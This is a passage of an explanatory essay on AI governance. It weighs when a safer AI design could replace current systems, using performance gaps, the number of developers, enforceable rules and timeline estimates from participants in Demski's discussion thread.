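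The scenario supports Demski's claim that an available alternative makes a warning easier to act on. It offers much less support for developing a completely new kind of AI, because the company mostly returns to an earlier way of reasoning and improves it. Even that decision comes from a committee with government members rather than from competition between companies.

### Conditions that would favour each side

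The performance gap can be expressed as a delay. If the abilities of present systems double every six months and a safer design has a quarter of their ability, the safer design is a year behind, provided it improves at the same rate. A government that could hold back every company might accept a year's delay, but a single company in close competition probably could not. If the safer design also improves more slowly, the gap keeps growing and Greenblatt's doubt looks justified. If the gap is close to zero, or customers prefer the safer design, companies may switch on their own, as they did with plastic billiard balls.

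The number of developers matters because one company that keeps the dangerous design may be enough to cause a disaster. If each of three companies has an 80 percent chance of switching voluntarily, and they decide independently, all three switch about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With ten companies, the chance is about 11 percent. In practice, companies do not decide independently, and a company may be more willing to switch once its rivals have. That makes the first switch especially hard, as it was for the railroads that put brakes on freight cars.

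A rule can remove this difficulty if governments can check who obeys it. CFCs came from a limited number of factories, and scientists could detect large violations in the air. Training the most capable AI also takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, but observers can't tell from outside what kind of model is in them. Inspectors would need access to the computers, and governments would have to agree on what counts as the safer design. If this isn't possible, Gietelink Oldenziel's alternatives of safeguards and direct mitigation look better, because a company can adopt many of them alone. His other alternative, a ban, needs enforcement as much as a new design does.

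Participants in Demski's thread differed most about how much time remained. One thought there was at least an 80 percent chance that systems resembling today's would reach human-level general ability within about five years, which would leave almost no time to start from scratch. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed much of the mathematical theory Demski mentioned, thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. Another participant suggested that future AI systems could finish promising but incomplete designs, so work that seems decades from practical use might still be worthwhile. Demski thought a nearly finished alternative would be worth far more than an idea left for AI to complete. If only a few years remain, small changes to existing models are much more likely to be ready than a new kind of AI. With 15 years or more, researchers could test several designs at increasing scale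 before any government had to decide whether to require one.
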